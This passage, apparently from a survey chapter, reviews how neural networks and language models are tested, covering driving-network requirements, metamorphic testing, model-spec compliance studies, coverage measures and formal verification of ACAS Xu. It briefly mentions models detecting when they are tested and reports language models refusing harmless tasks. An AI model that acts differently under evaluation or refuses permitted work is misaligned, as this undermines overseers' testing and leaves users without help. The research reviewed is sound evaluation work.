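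Changing only the colour of the car in front led the driving network to violate the close-following requirement, and blue, green and teal did so consistently. The testers had not listed teal, but a vision-language model identified it by comparing the pictures before and after editing. Replacing the car with a truck also caused many failures. The team also tested a network that finds big rocks in pictures from Mars rovers. They added a dust storm, which did not appear in the available data, and the network missed rocks. Changing the background caused no violations of four of the seven driving requirements.

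A person still has to decide which features are irrelevant. Mozumder and colleagues give the example of a rule against passing a stopped school bus. If the editing model turns the bus into a saloon car, the rule no longer applies and the old expected output is wrong. Similarly, if the dust storm were thick enough to hide a rock from a human, it would be unreasonable to require the network to find it.

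At the edge of a domain, a tester may know what the system should do on each side but not which side an image falls on. The two requirements about a car 10 metres ahead have the same problem, although that limit is inside the ODD. When the light is green, the network must not accelerate if the car is 9.5 metres ahead, but must accelerate if it is 10.5 metres ahead. Mozumder and colleagues admit that people would struggle to tell these distances apart. A more practical requirement would accept either output in a band around 10 metres.

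The edges of an ODD are easier to test when the tester can measure them. The digit requirements call for extremes of thickness, slant and height, which the team measured with a program. About 97 per cent of tests passed for five of the six requirements, but fewer passed for very thick 7s. These are the extremes of one dataset, and a developer might set the edge of an ODD elsewhere. When all the inputs are numerical, a tool can examine the edge directly. Cofer reports that such an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

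For inputs outside normal operation, there may be no correct output. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue that specifications should cover only the inputs a network will meet in normal operation, because there is no reason to require particular behaviour on others. They add that in most cases nobody can define that set precisely. Their position is sensible for specifying the network, but the aircraft or car that uses it must still handle unexpected inputs.

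Engineers usually require the system to reject inputs from outside the ODD, for example by raising an alarm or handing over to a backup. This gives the tester an oracle again, because the correct response to an input deliberately built outside the ODD is "reject". A second requirement must limit how often the system rejects inputs from inside it. Suppose that a monitor catches 99 per cent of inputs from outside the ODD and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of those from inside. If one input in a thousand comes from outside, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false.

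Language models should reject a question that rests on a false premise and answer an ordinary one, but they sometimes fail at both. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models a set of elementary tasks. In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6 per cent of the time, although every task was harmless.

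### Checking relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs for different inputs relate as they should, even when the tester doesn't know the correct outputs. For the altitude limiter, a suitable relation is that raising the requested altitude by one foot should never lower the output. The limiter returns 31,216 for a request of 31,216 feet but 0 for a request of 31,217 feet, so the tester can report a fault without consulting the requirement for either value.

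The method does not make the faulty altitude easier to find, since only this one pair out of 40,000 reveals it. It also misses consistent errors. A limiter that returned 0 for every altitude would satisfy the relation.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a study of metamorphic testing on language models. The researchers collected 191 relations, such as the rule that rephrasing a question should not change the answer, and implemented 36 of them in a tool. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the tool, reports 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tasks included answering questions about a text and judging whether a review is positive.

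*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that the models tested violated metamorphic relations in 18 per cent of tests on average. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14 per cent, and rates for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80 per cent. These models are now several generations old, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

The false alarms are likely to be a more lasting problem. When the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, about 62 per cent were real. If that sample was typical, the true failure rate was nearer 11 per cent than 18. For some combinations of relation and task every violation was real, while for others 70 per cent were false. Language is ambiguous, and an automatic rewording can change the right answer. Metamorphic testing removes the need to know each answer, but the tester must be sure the relation holds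 for each pair of inputs.

### Language models and their written specifications

Several AI companies publish documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, that describe how their language models should behave. These documents are the closest thing a general-purpose language model has to a set of requirements, though they cover matters that are difficult to check, such as honesty and tone.

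*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned three such documents into tests. It split them into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write prompts probing each one, keeping 20 per statement. Sixteen models answered the prompts, and other models judged whether each answer complied. When the judge, the tested model and the document all came from the same developer, Anthropic's models were rated compliant 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent.

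The ranking is of limited use, partly because the document used for Google is a 2022 set of rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot. The percentages also do not estimate how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use, because the team chose some prompts to draw compliant answers and others to draw noncompliant ones.

Ahmed and colleagues attributed one low score to the wording of OpenAI's specification, which instructed the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm but also to stick to generic advice and disclaim expertise. When a test called for help in an emergency, the models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Training a model to raise this score would have made it less useful to someone whose friend had stopped breathing.

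In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of defect. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversation, and had models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs. Twelve models responded to more than 300,000 such requests.

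The team reasoned that models should disagree most where a specification is vague or contradictory, because those parts give inconsistent training signals. They scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured a value, and measured the spread of scores between models. They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five broke it in 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1 per cent of scenarios where they disagreed strongly.

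When Zhang and colleagues read these cases, they found contradictions and gaps in the specification. It asks the model to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information. For some requests with a plausible research purpose, answering broke one rule and refusing broke the other. In another case, a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence from household items. Every model refused, but only some suggested safer alternatives. All of the answers counted as compliant because the specification did not distinguish between them.

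The judges were another weak point. Three models assessed the same 5,000 answers, and each pair agreed on only 68 to 77 per cent of them. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent of the answers as problematic, while o3 flagged 36 per cent. In one case, a model gave a parent the home science curriculum they had asked for, which left out evolution and climate change. o3 found nothing false in the curriculum, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omission a breach of factual accuracy. People could easily disagree about this too. When a requirement is open to interpretation, the choice of oracle can affect the result more than the choice of model under test.

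### Passing once and passing every time

A tester of conventional software can check one ordinary value instead of all the values near it. If an altitude limiter handles 10,000 feet correctly, it will probably handle 10,001, because the same lines of code process both. Kelly and colleagues tested whether the same assumption holds for language models.

Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family contains four versions of one elementary task, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The versions differ in names, order or layout, and may have different answers, but they need the same skill. Each model attempted every prompt six times. From these attempts, the team calculated the chance of succeeding on a single try and the chance of succeeding 16 times in a row, with four tries at each of the four versions.

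| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try and averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure. Some drop is inevitable because all 16 attempts must succeed. If every attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8 per cent chance of success, it would complete about 70 per cent of families. It did much better because most of its failures were on prompts it got wrong repeatedly.

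More important for testing, failures within a family were usually confined to one of its four versions. Among the 12 best models, this was true of 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version had 78 failed attempts, and the other three had 11 in total. Passing one version was therefore only weak evidence that a model would pass another, and a suite with one test per requirement would have missed many of these faults.

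Repeating a test helps catch intermittent failures. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right. A model that fails one time in six has an 83 per cent chance of passing a single test and a 48 per cent chance of passing four in a row.

The results also depend on the model's settings. When the team reduced the amount of reasoning that Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its score on all 16 tries fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent for vision tasks. If a developer tests a model at one setting and deploys it at another to save money, the tests do not cover the deployed system.

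The team kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. They also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual people solved 90.8 per cent of the original prompts in the final set, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and each person tried a prompt only once.

### Requirements that nobody wrote

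In *RBT4DNN*, 10,000 tests found no failures on two of the driving requirements. By the formula for failure-free testing, the network's failure rate on them is below about three in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is useful but applies only to those requirements and to images from that generator. It also assumes that the network behaves the same in use as in testing, which is doubtful for a model that can detect when it is being tested.

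The generator seriously restricts the tests because it learned from the training images. Mozumder and colleagues wanted the generated images to be as varied as the training images that met the same precondition, and found that the variety closely matched. But if the training data contains no fog, the tests will probably contain none either, so they would miss failures in a condition the network was never trained on. Adding conditions by hand, as with the Mars dust storm, helps only with the conditions that someone lists.

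Even with perfect images, the tests would have a larger gap because the requirements omit some situations. The seven driving requirements concern other vehicles, traffic lights and lanes, and none covers pedestrians. A network that ignored pedestrians could pass every test, even if the images were full of them, because the tests check only whether it accelerated or steered correctly for the vehicles, lights and lanes. The requirements also don't specify how to steer when a car is close ahead in a middle lane and nothing is alongside, so a network that swerved sharply every time would get the same score as one that drove straight on.

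In the conventional version of the altitude limiter, the unrequested line showed up as code that no test had run. Testing only inputs and outputs gives no such clue. The methods that came closest to finding missing requirements relied on visible symptoms. The colour teal was found because the car broke an existing rule about acceleration, and the gaps in OpenAI's specification were found because models gave different answers. If a network consistently does something that no postcondition checks, its test results will look the same as if it didn't.

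## Experiments on structural coverage of networks

Every test of a network runs the same code, so in 2017 researchers began measuring which neurons the tests exercised rather than which lines of code they ran. This measure would be useful if test suites with higher coverage found more faults, or if gaps in coverage helped engineers find behaviour missing from the requirements. Most of the experiments examined the first possibility and found a weak link between coverage and the number of faults found.

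### Counting active neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced the first of these measures. For most of the networks they tested, a single randomly chosen input ran 100 per cent of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. They therefore proposed counting neurons:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons with a(x, n) > t for at least one test x) / N

Here a(x, n) is the activation of neuron n on input x, N is the number of neurons, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses, often zero.

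A network of two neurons shows how little full coverage can guarantee. It computes

y = ReLU(x) − 5 ReLU(x − 0.5)

and the requirement is that y is never negative. The single test x = 0.6 gives the neurons activations of 0.6 and 0.1. Both are above zero, so neuron coverage is 100 per cent, and the output is 0.1, so the test passes. But from 0.5 upwards the output equals 2.5 − 4x, which is negative for every x above 0.625. At x = 1 it is −1.5. Neuron coverage records only that the second neuron was on, while the fault depends on how strongly it was on.

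A threshold above zero creates a different problem, because rescaling the weights can then change the coverage without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x) and passes the result on with a weight of 2, so that it contributes 2 ReLU(x) to the next layer. Multiplying its incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten makes the contribution 0.2 ReLU(10x), which equals 2 ReLU(x) for every x. With a threshold of 0.5 and a test at x = 0.3, the original neuron has an activation of 0.3 and counts as uncovered, while the rescaled one has an activation of 3 and counts as covered.

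Pei and colleagues compare an inactive neuron to a line of code that runs for only one input value, like the hidden branch in the altitude limiter. They illustrate this with an imaginary network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to red, and the network misclassifies a clown's red nose as a car. Random tests would rarely include a clown, and neuron coverage does not require one, because an ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red neuron.

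Their tool, also called DeepXplore, starts from an unlabelled image and several networks trained for the same task. It repeatedly adjusts the image to make the networks disagree and to activate neurons that no earlier test has covered. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network turned left correctly at a bend, but steered into the guardrail when the tool darkened the picture slightly. Since the tool searches directly for disagreement, these errors do not show that coverage helped to find them. Pei and colleagues defend combining the two goals by arguing that a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same underlying fault.

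### Recording how strongly neurons fire

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, went beyond on and off. They run the training data through the network and note each neuron's lowest and highest activation. The range between the two is the neuron's "major function region", and everything outside it is the "corner-case region". Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, set out the resulting measures in a common form:

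| Measure | What some test x must achieve | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | a(x, n) falls in one of k equal sections between low(n) and high(n) | Sections reached / (k × N) |
| Neuron boundary coverage | a(x, n) > high(n), or a(x, n) < low(n) | Boundaries crossed / 2N |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | a(x, n) > high(n) | Upper boundaries crossed / N |
| Top-k neuron coverage | n is among the k most active neurons in its layer | Neurons that qualify / N |

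The k-multisection measure is unaffected by rescaling, because a neuron's range scales with its activations, but it can still miss a narrow fault. Suppose the altitude limiter's training data runs from 0 to 40,000 feet. The activation of neuron 3 then ranges from 0 to 8,784, and with k set to 1,000 each section is about 8.8 wide. A test at every multiple of eight feet reaches every section of the three neurons that cause the defect. All 5,001 tests pass, but none is at 31,217 feet. With k at 10,000, the sections would be narrower than one foot, and the tester would have to test the upper range exhaustively, trying every altitude from 31,217 to 40,000 feet.

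Boundary coverage includes targets that no test can reach. A ReLU neuron that was off for at least one training example has a lower boundary of zero, and its activation can never go below that. If this is true of every neuron, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50 per cent. Usman and colleagues report boundary coverage of 0.58 per cent for LeNet-5, a network that classifies handwritten digits. This is exactly half its strong activation coverage of 1.16 per cent, as one would expect if no test had crossed a lower boundary.

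Ma and colleagues tried their measures on five networks. They used the original test images and adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong although a person would see no important difference. The measures distinguished the two kinds of image, and the team concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of finding defects. But the experiment shows only that adding known failures changes coverage. It does not show that a suite with higher coverage will contain more failures, which is what a tester needs to know.

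### Pairs of neurons

A neuron matters because of its effect on later neurons, so *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines four coverage criteria based on that effect. The criteria adapt MC/DC, in which each condition has to change the outcome by itself, by treating a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Each criterion compares two tests. A neuron changes sign between them if its sum before ReLU is negative in one test and zero or more in the other.

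| Criterion | Neuron in the earlier layer | Neuron in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Changes sign while the rest of its layer does not | Changes sign |
| Sign-value | Changes sign while the rest of its layer does not | Keeps its sign, but its value changes significantly |
| Value-sign | Changes value significantly while no neuron in its layer changes sign | Changes sign |
| Value-value | Changes value significantly while no neuron in its layer changes sign | Keeps its sign, but its value changes significantly |

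Coverage is the share of connected pairs for which the test suite contains two suitable tests. The tester has to decide how large a change must be to count as significant.

Sign-value coverage would catch the defect in the altitude limiter. With neuron 4 as the condition and the output as the decision, neuron 4 has to change sign while the other four neurons keep theirs. The only pair of whole-number altitudes that does this is 31,216 and 31,217. The output falls from 31,216 to 0 between them, and a tester who compares it with the requirement finds the fault. The criterion works so well here because the fault lies exactly where the neurons switch.

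In the two-neuron network, the fault begins at 0.625, where neither neuron switches. Tests at −1, 0.4 and 0.6 give outputs of 0, 0.4 and 0.1. If a change of 0.25 counts as significant, these three tests achieve full sign-value coverage, and they all pass. Sign-sign coverage would expose the fault, but only because the requirement happens to concern the sign of the output. Covering the second neuron requires a negative output, which violates the requirement. No two tests can cover the first neuron, so sign-sign coverage of this network cannot exceed 50 per cent.

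*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) added combinations of neurons within a layer. Its measure takes two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and requires tests for every on-off combination of any two of the three. If the nose and colour neurons shared a layer, it would require an image that activates both. This measure is much harder to satisfy than neuron coverage. Across three small digit-reading networks, ten random images achieved 30.5 per cent neuron coverage but 8.9 per cent on the new measure. After 550 images chosen to raise coverage, the figures were 98.5 and 31 per cent.

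### Surprise, importance and paths

Other researchers looked at the activations as a whole. *Surprise adequacy* measures how much an input's activations differ from those that the training data produced. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe two versions. One estimates how likely the input is given the training data, and the other uses the distance between the activations. To turn either into a coverage measure, the tester divides the scale from 0 to an upper limit into m buckets:

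surprise coverage = (buckets that contain at least one test's surprise score) / m

If the training data for the two-neuron network runs from 0 to 0.6, an input of 1 produces activations of 1 and 0.5, while the nearest training example produces 0.6 and 0.1. The distance between these activations is about 0.57, whereas the distance for an input of 0.3 is near zero. Choosing inputs with high surprise would therefore lead the tester towards the faulty region. It would not if the training data covered that region and the network had learned it badly.

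Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, objected that simple counts treat all neurons alike, although some barely affect the answer. They start from the network's output score and divide it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. If neuron k in the later layer has relevance R(k), neuron j in the layer before it receives

R(j) = Σₖ [a(j) w(j, k) / Σᵢ a(i) w(i, k)] × R(k)

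where w(j, k) is the weight from j to k. (The published formula also has a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) A neuron thus receives credit in proportion to its activation multiplied by its outgoing weight. Rescaling a neuron leaves this product unchanged, so it cannot alter which neurons seem important.

Importance-driven coverage picks the m most important neurons in a layer, groups each one's training activations into clusters, and measures the share of all combinations of clusters that the tests reach. The number of combinations grows very quickly with m. Two clusters for each of the 84 neurons in one layer of LeNet-5 would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations, so Gerasimou and colleagues used between 6 and 12 neurons. Coverage depends heavily on m. For one set of tests on LeNet-4, a smaller digit-recognition network, it was 65.8 per cent with six neurons and 18.1 per cent with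 ten.

To see whether the measure responds to meaningful variety, they added noise to the pixels that mattered most to the network's decision and, in a separate test set, to random pixels. Coverage was always slightly higher for the important pixels. With six neurons, coverage of LeNet-4 was 65.8 per cent for the important pixels and 64.2 per cent for the random ones.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, used the same way of assigning credit to find a "critical decision path", the small set of neurons in each layer that accounts for most of a decision. *NPC* stands for neuron path coverage. In one image classifier, the path took up 13.3 per cent of the neurons in each layer on average. Setting those neurons to zero changed the network's answer for every image, while setting all the others to zero changed only 1.5 per cent of answers. The method groups the paths of the training images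 into k clusters per class and compares each test's path with the typical path of each cluster in its predicted class. It measures the similarity in every layer and divides it into m buckets:

path coverage = (buckets reached) / (classes × k × layers × m)

A second version compares the activations along the path instead. *Themis* (2024), a paper on a later testing tool, traces path-based coverage back to DeepPath, a measure that follows chains of connected neurons.

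Xie and colleagues have the best argument for treating the neurons they select as a counterpart to program paths, because removing those neurons changes the network's decision. But a path shows only which neurons produced an answer, not whether a requirement calls for that answer.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Full neuron coverage was very easy to achieve. Sekhon reached it with two images on LeNet-1, the smallest digit reader in these experiments, and continued to find errors afterwards. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sun, Huang and colleagues examined whether coverage reveals that tests omit most of a network's task. They trained ten networks to read digits and tested them only on images of the digit 0. All ten still had more than 90 per cent neuron coverage. Sign-sign coverage reflected the missing digits better, rising steadily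 as the team added them to the tests.

Sun and colleagues also generated tests to satisfy their four criteria, and between 2.4 and 21.1 per cent of the resulting pairs were adversarial examples, depending on the network and criterion. They built the pairs by searching for images that were as similar as possible, which is also a way to look for adversarial examples, so the search rather than the criteria may explain some of these results.

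Usman and colleagues compared 14 measures, counting different settings of the same measure separately, in three experiments on networks that read digits. In the first, they kept the number of images at 800 and raised the number of different digits from one to ten. In the other two, they replaced up to a tenth of 1,000 ordinary images with adversarial examples or with "poisoned" images. The poisoned images carried a small white square, which the network had learned to read as a 7 from tampered training data.

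| Measure | More kinds of digit | More adversarial images | More poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | No change | No change | No change |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.2 or 0.75 | Rose | No change | No change |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| k-multisection, k = 10 or 1,000 | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Boundary and strong activation | Rose | Rose | Rose |
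| Top-k, k = 10 | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Sign-sign | No change | Rose | No change |
| Sign-value | No change | Rose | Fell |
| Value-sign | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| Value-value | Rose | No change | No change |

Only five of the 14 rose in all three experiments. One of these, top-k coverage with k = 1,000, is doubtful. By definition, increasing k cannot lower coverage, yet on the standard test images for LeNet-1 the tool reported 88.57 per cent for k = 10 and 1 per cent for k = 1,000. The tool must therefore have calculated something other than top-k coverage as defined.

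The table also doesn't show the size of the changes. Usman and colleagues divided each measure's changes by the difference between its largest and smallest change, so a rise of a tenth of a percentage point can look as large as a rise of 50. And when they added faulty images, accuracy was already a clear signal, falling from 98.2 to 88.5 per cent with the adversarial images and from 98.5 to 89.6 per cent with the poisoned ones. Unlike accuracy, though, coverage can be calculated before anyone has labelled the images, which is a practical advantage.

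Sign-sign coverage stayed at zero even when the tests included all ten digits, whereas Sun and colleagues had seen it rise steadily. This is probably because Usman and colleagues applied the measure to groups of neurons to save computation, which requires all the neurons in a group to change sign together. Two teams can therefore report very different results for a measure with the same name.

Measured coverage can depend as much on the settings as on the tests. For ResNet20, a classifier of small colour photographs, raising the neuron coverage threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut coverage from 99 to 14 per cent on the same images. An aviation authority can require 100 per cent statement coverage because the term has a fixed meaning, but a requirement for 90 per cent neuron coverage would mean little without a stated threshold. The rescaling example shows that even with a fixed threshold, a developer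 could meet the requirement by editing the weights.

Adversarial images are also an easy test for coverage, because they produce unusual activations. Ordinary errors on natural images are harder to detect. Xie and colleagues report that Li and colleagues compared equal-sized sets of natural images with different shares of errors, and found that existing measures could not reliably distinguish them. They also cite a study by Harel-Canada and colleagues, in which neuron coverage had no strong or positive correlation with finding defects, with how natural the test images looked, or with how evenly the tests covered the possible outputs. Xie and colleagues say that their path measures respond to natural errors.

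Dong and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, which took more than 6,100 hours on graphics processors. They trained 25 networks to classify digits or small colour photographs and attacked each one in three ways to produce adversarial examples. They then retrained each network separately on each of its three sets of examples, which gave them 100 networks including the originals. For each network, they measured coverage and estimated robustness. One of the robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an image that could make the network misclassify it.

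They compared coverage with robustness using Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often the network with higher coverage in a pair is also the more robust. It is 1 if this is true of every pair and −1 if it is true of none. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, the correlations were between −0.16 and −0.29. A correlation of −0.29 means that, ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65 per cent of pairs. Only strong activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, and it did so weakly and only on the colour photographs.

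An important limitation of this comparison is that Dong and colleagues used the same standard test images for every network trained on the same data. They learned whether networks with higher coverage were more robust, but a tester usually has one network and wants to know which of two test suites is better. Software testers wouldn't expect statement coverage to show which of two unrelated programs has fewer bugs, either.

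Dong and colleagues also added the adversarial examples to the tests and measured how much coverage rose. Larger rises did not go with larger gains in robustness after retraining, and the only significant correlation was negative, for top-k coverage on the colour photographs. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because retraining in effect produces a new network, whereas fixing a bug in ordinary software leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

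These networks are small by the standards of 2026, and most of them classify images. Language models would pose other problems for the measures. Sekhon points out that Sun and colleagues' criteria do not extend to attention networks, the design behind current language models. Simple counts would be too easy to satisfy, because a language model recalculates each neuron's activation for every token, or word fragment, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives every neuron 1,000 chances to exceed the threshold. Measures based on combinations of neurons would have too many combinations to cover. Sekhon counted 651,720 groups of three neurons in LeNet-5, while two adjacent layers of 10,000 neurons each would contain about 500 billion.

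### What a gap in coverage means

In conventional software, coverage can lead engineers to missing requirements or unrequested functions. A measure for neural networks might not do this even if it tracked faults perfectly. In *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, Ashmore and Banks (2021) conclude that current measures for networks cannot give the same level of confidence as coverage in conventional software. Ashmore had reason to hope for a more favorable result, since he helped develop the criteria based on MC/DC.

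According to Ashmore and Banks, conventional coverage depends on a complete set of requirements, which engineers can break down until each part corresponds to a piece of code. It also depends on a close link between the code's structure and its behaviour, and on efficient measurement. They find that none of these conditions holds for networks. Even measurement can be a problem, since highly optimised hardware may not expose individual activations.

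The altitude limiter's untested line gave both the condition for running it and the result, so an engineer following up the gap knew which requirement to look for. Usman and colleagues describe a digit reader in which one neuron in the second layer never activated during testing. They suggest that the network may not need the neuron or that the tests may not have exercised it properly, but neither explanation points the engineer to a requirement.

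The engineer could search for an image that activates the neuron. If the search produces a pattern that no camera would record, no requirement defines the correct output for it. If the search produces a realistic digit, the engineer can label it and run the test. This covers the neuron, but the neuron may contribute to many different answers, and the engineer still doesn't know which behaviour the tests missed.

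Some coverage gaps do not correspond to any untested behaviour. Rescaling a neuron can create or remove a gap without changing any output. The first neuron in the two-neuron example cannot meet sign-sign coverage, but developers could not delete it like dead code, because without it the network would never produce a positive output.

Unwanted behaviour can also exist without causing a gap in coverage, as the altitude limiter's defect does under neuron coverage. Full coverage therefore cannot support a claim that a network has no unintended functions.

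### Other uses for the measurements

Ashmore and Banks still think the measurements are worth taking. Developers could use them to decide whether to collect more training data, to generate useful additional inputs, or to compare the training data with the data set aside for verification. Developers could also use them to help choose between networks that perform equally well and to help monitor a network in operation.

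Usman and colleagues' results support using coverage to compare datasets. Across five networks, the standard test images achieved boundary coverage of only 0.6 to 5.6 per cent, so they rarely pushed a neuron beyond the range it had shown in training. A developer who wanted unfamiliar conditions in the test data would learn from this, but not from the accuracy score alone, that they were probably missing. For TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position from pictures of a runway, the simulated test images reached only 62 per cent of the sections with k set to 10, which is a good reason to look for more varied pictures.

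Choosing the network with higher coverage has less support. Sun and colleagues compared two digit readers, one with 14,208 hidden neurons and the other with 1,536. In one pair of feature maps, sign-sign coverage was 99.7 per cent for the larger network and 100 per cent for the smaller. But 7.6 per cent of the tests generated for the smaller network were adversarial examples, compared with 1.6 per cent for the larger, so the weaker network had slightly higher coverage. Dong and colleagues' negative correlations are another reason not to choose a network this way.

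Monitoring looks more promising. When Usman and colleagues ran 1,000 clean images through the network with the white-square fault, no neuron exceeded its training range on more than about one image. After they replaced 100 of the images with poisoned ones, at least one neuron exceeded its range on about 65 images. A monitor could raise an alarm in such cases without needing the right answer or a requirement to check. It would still miss faults that produce ordinary activations. If the training data for the two-neuron network ran from 0 to 1, an input of 0.9 would give a forbidden output of −1.1 with both neurons well within their training ranges.

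## Proofs that a network meets a stated requirement

Formal verification combines requirements-based testing and structural analysis. The property to check comes from the requirements, as a test case does, but the proof uses the network's weights. A successful proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that testers would be unlikely to try.

Cordeiro and colleagues give the problem a standard form. For a network f, a precondition P and a postcondition Q, a tool has to decide whether

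for every input x: if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds

The tool looks for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but produces an output that violates Q. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on that input to confirm the failure. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time before doing either.

### Bounds and cases

Take a network with two neurons and two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

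y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each neuron's activation lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

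An upper bound of 2 does not show whether the network meets the required limit of 1.5. Either the network can exceed the limit or the bound is too loose. Here the bound is too loose, because an output of 2 would require x₁ to exceed x₂ by 1 and x₂ to exceed x₁ by 1 at the same time.

Case splitting removes the contradiction. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron is off and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ > x₁, the first neuron is off and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds.

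Splitting all N neurons of a network this way can produce up to 2ᴺ cases, so tools look for better bounds before they split. When a neuron's sum z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the proof needs no splitting. This method, linear bound propagation, works better than plain intervals because it tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. In larger networks the linear bounds also lose precision, so the leading tools alternate between tightening bounds and splitting the cases that remain undecided.

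Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* shows how quickly bounds computed with plain intervals widen. A toy network with 12 neurons in four layers takes six numbers, including an aircraft's weight and speed, and scores two options, landing and going around. The property to prove is that landing scores higher whenever all six inputs lie between −1 and 1. After the first layer, no activation can exceed about 6. At the output, the method can only bound the landing score minus the go-around score between −6,171 and 5,000, so it can't prove the property and raises an alarm.

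The alarm is false because the figure of −6,171 requires one neuron in the third layer to be at its maximum and at zero at the same time. Urban then uses a symbolic method that keeps each neuron's formula as well as its range. With these formulas and a single split on whether one neuron in the fourth layer is active, Urban shows that landing scores at least 197 higher in every case.

### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

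ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified avionics. They then trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

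Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with their tool, Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex uses separate variables for each neuron's values before and after ReLU, and allows them to mismatch while it works on the rest of the problem. It then repairs the mismatches, and splits a neuron into on and off cases only after repairing it five times.

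| Property | Requirement | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Similar situation: "clear" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3 and 4 | Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" | Proved for 42 networks each | 8 and 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5 |
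| 6, 9 and 10 | Consistent advice in a particular region | Proved for 1 network each | 50, 28 and 6 |
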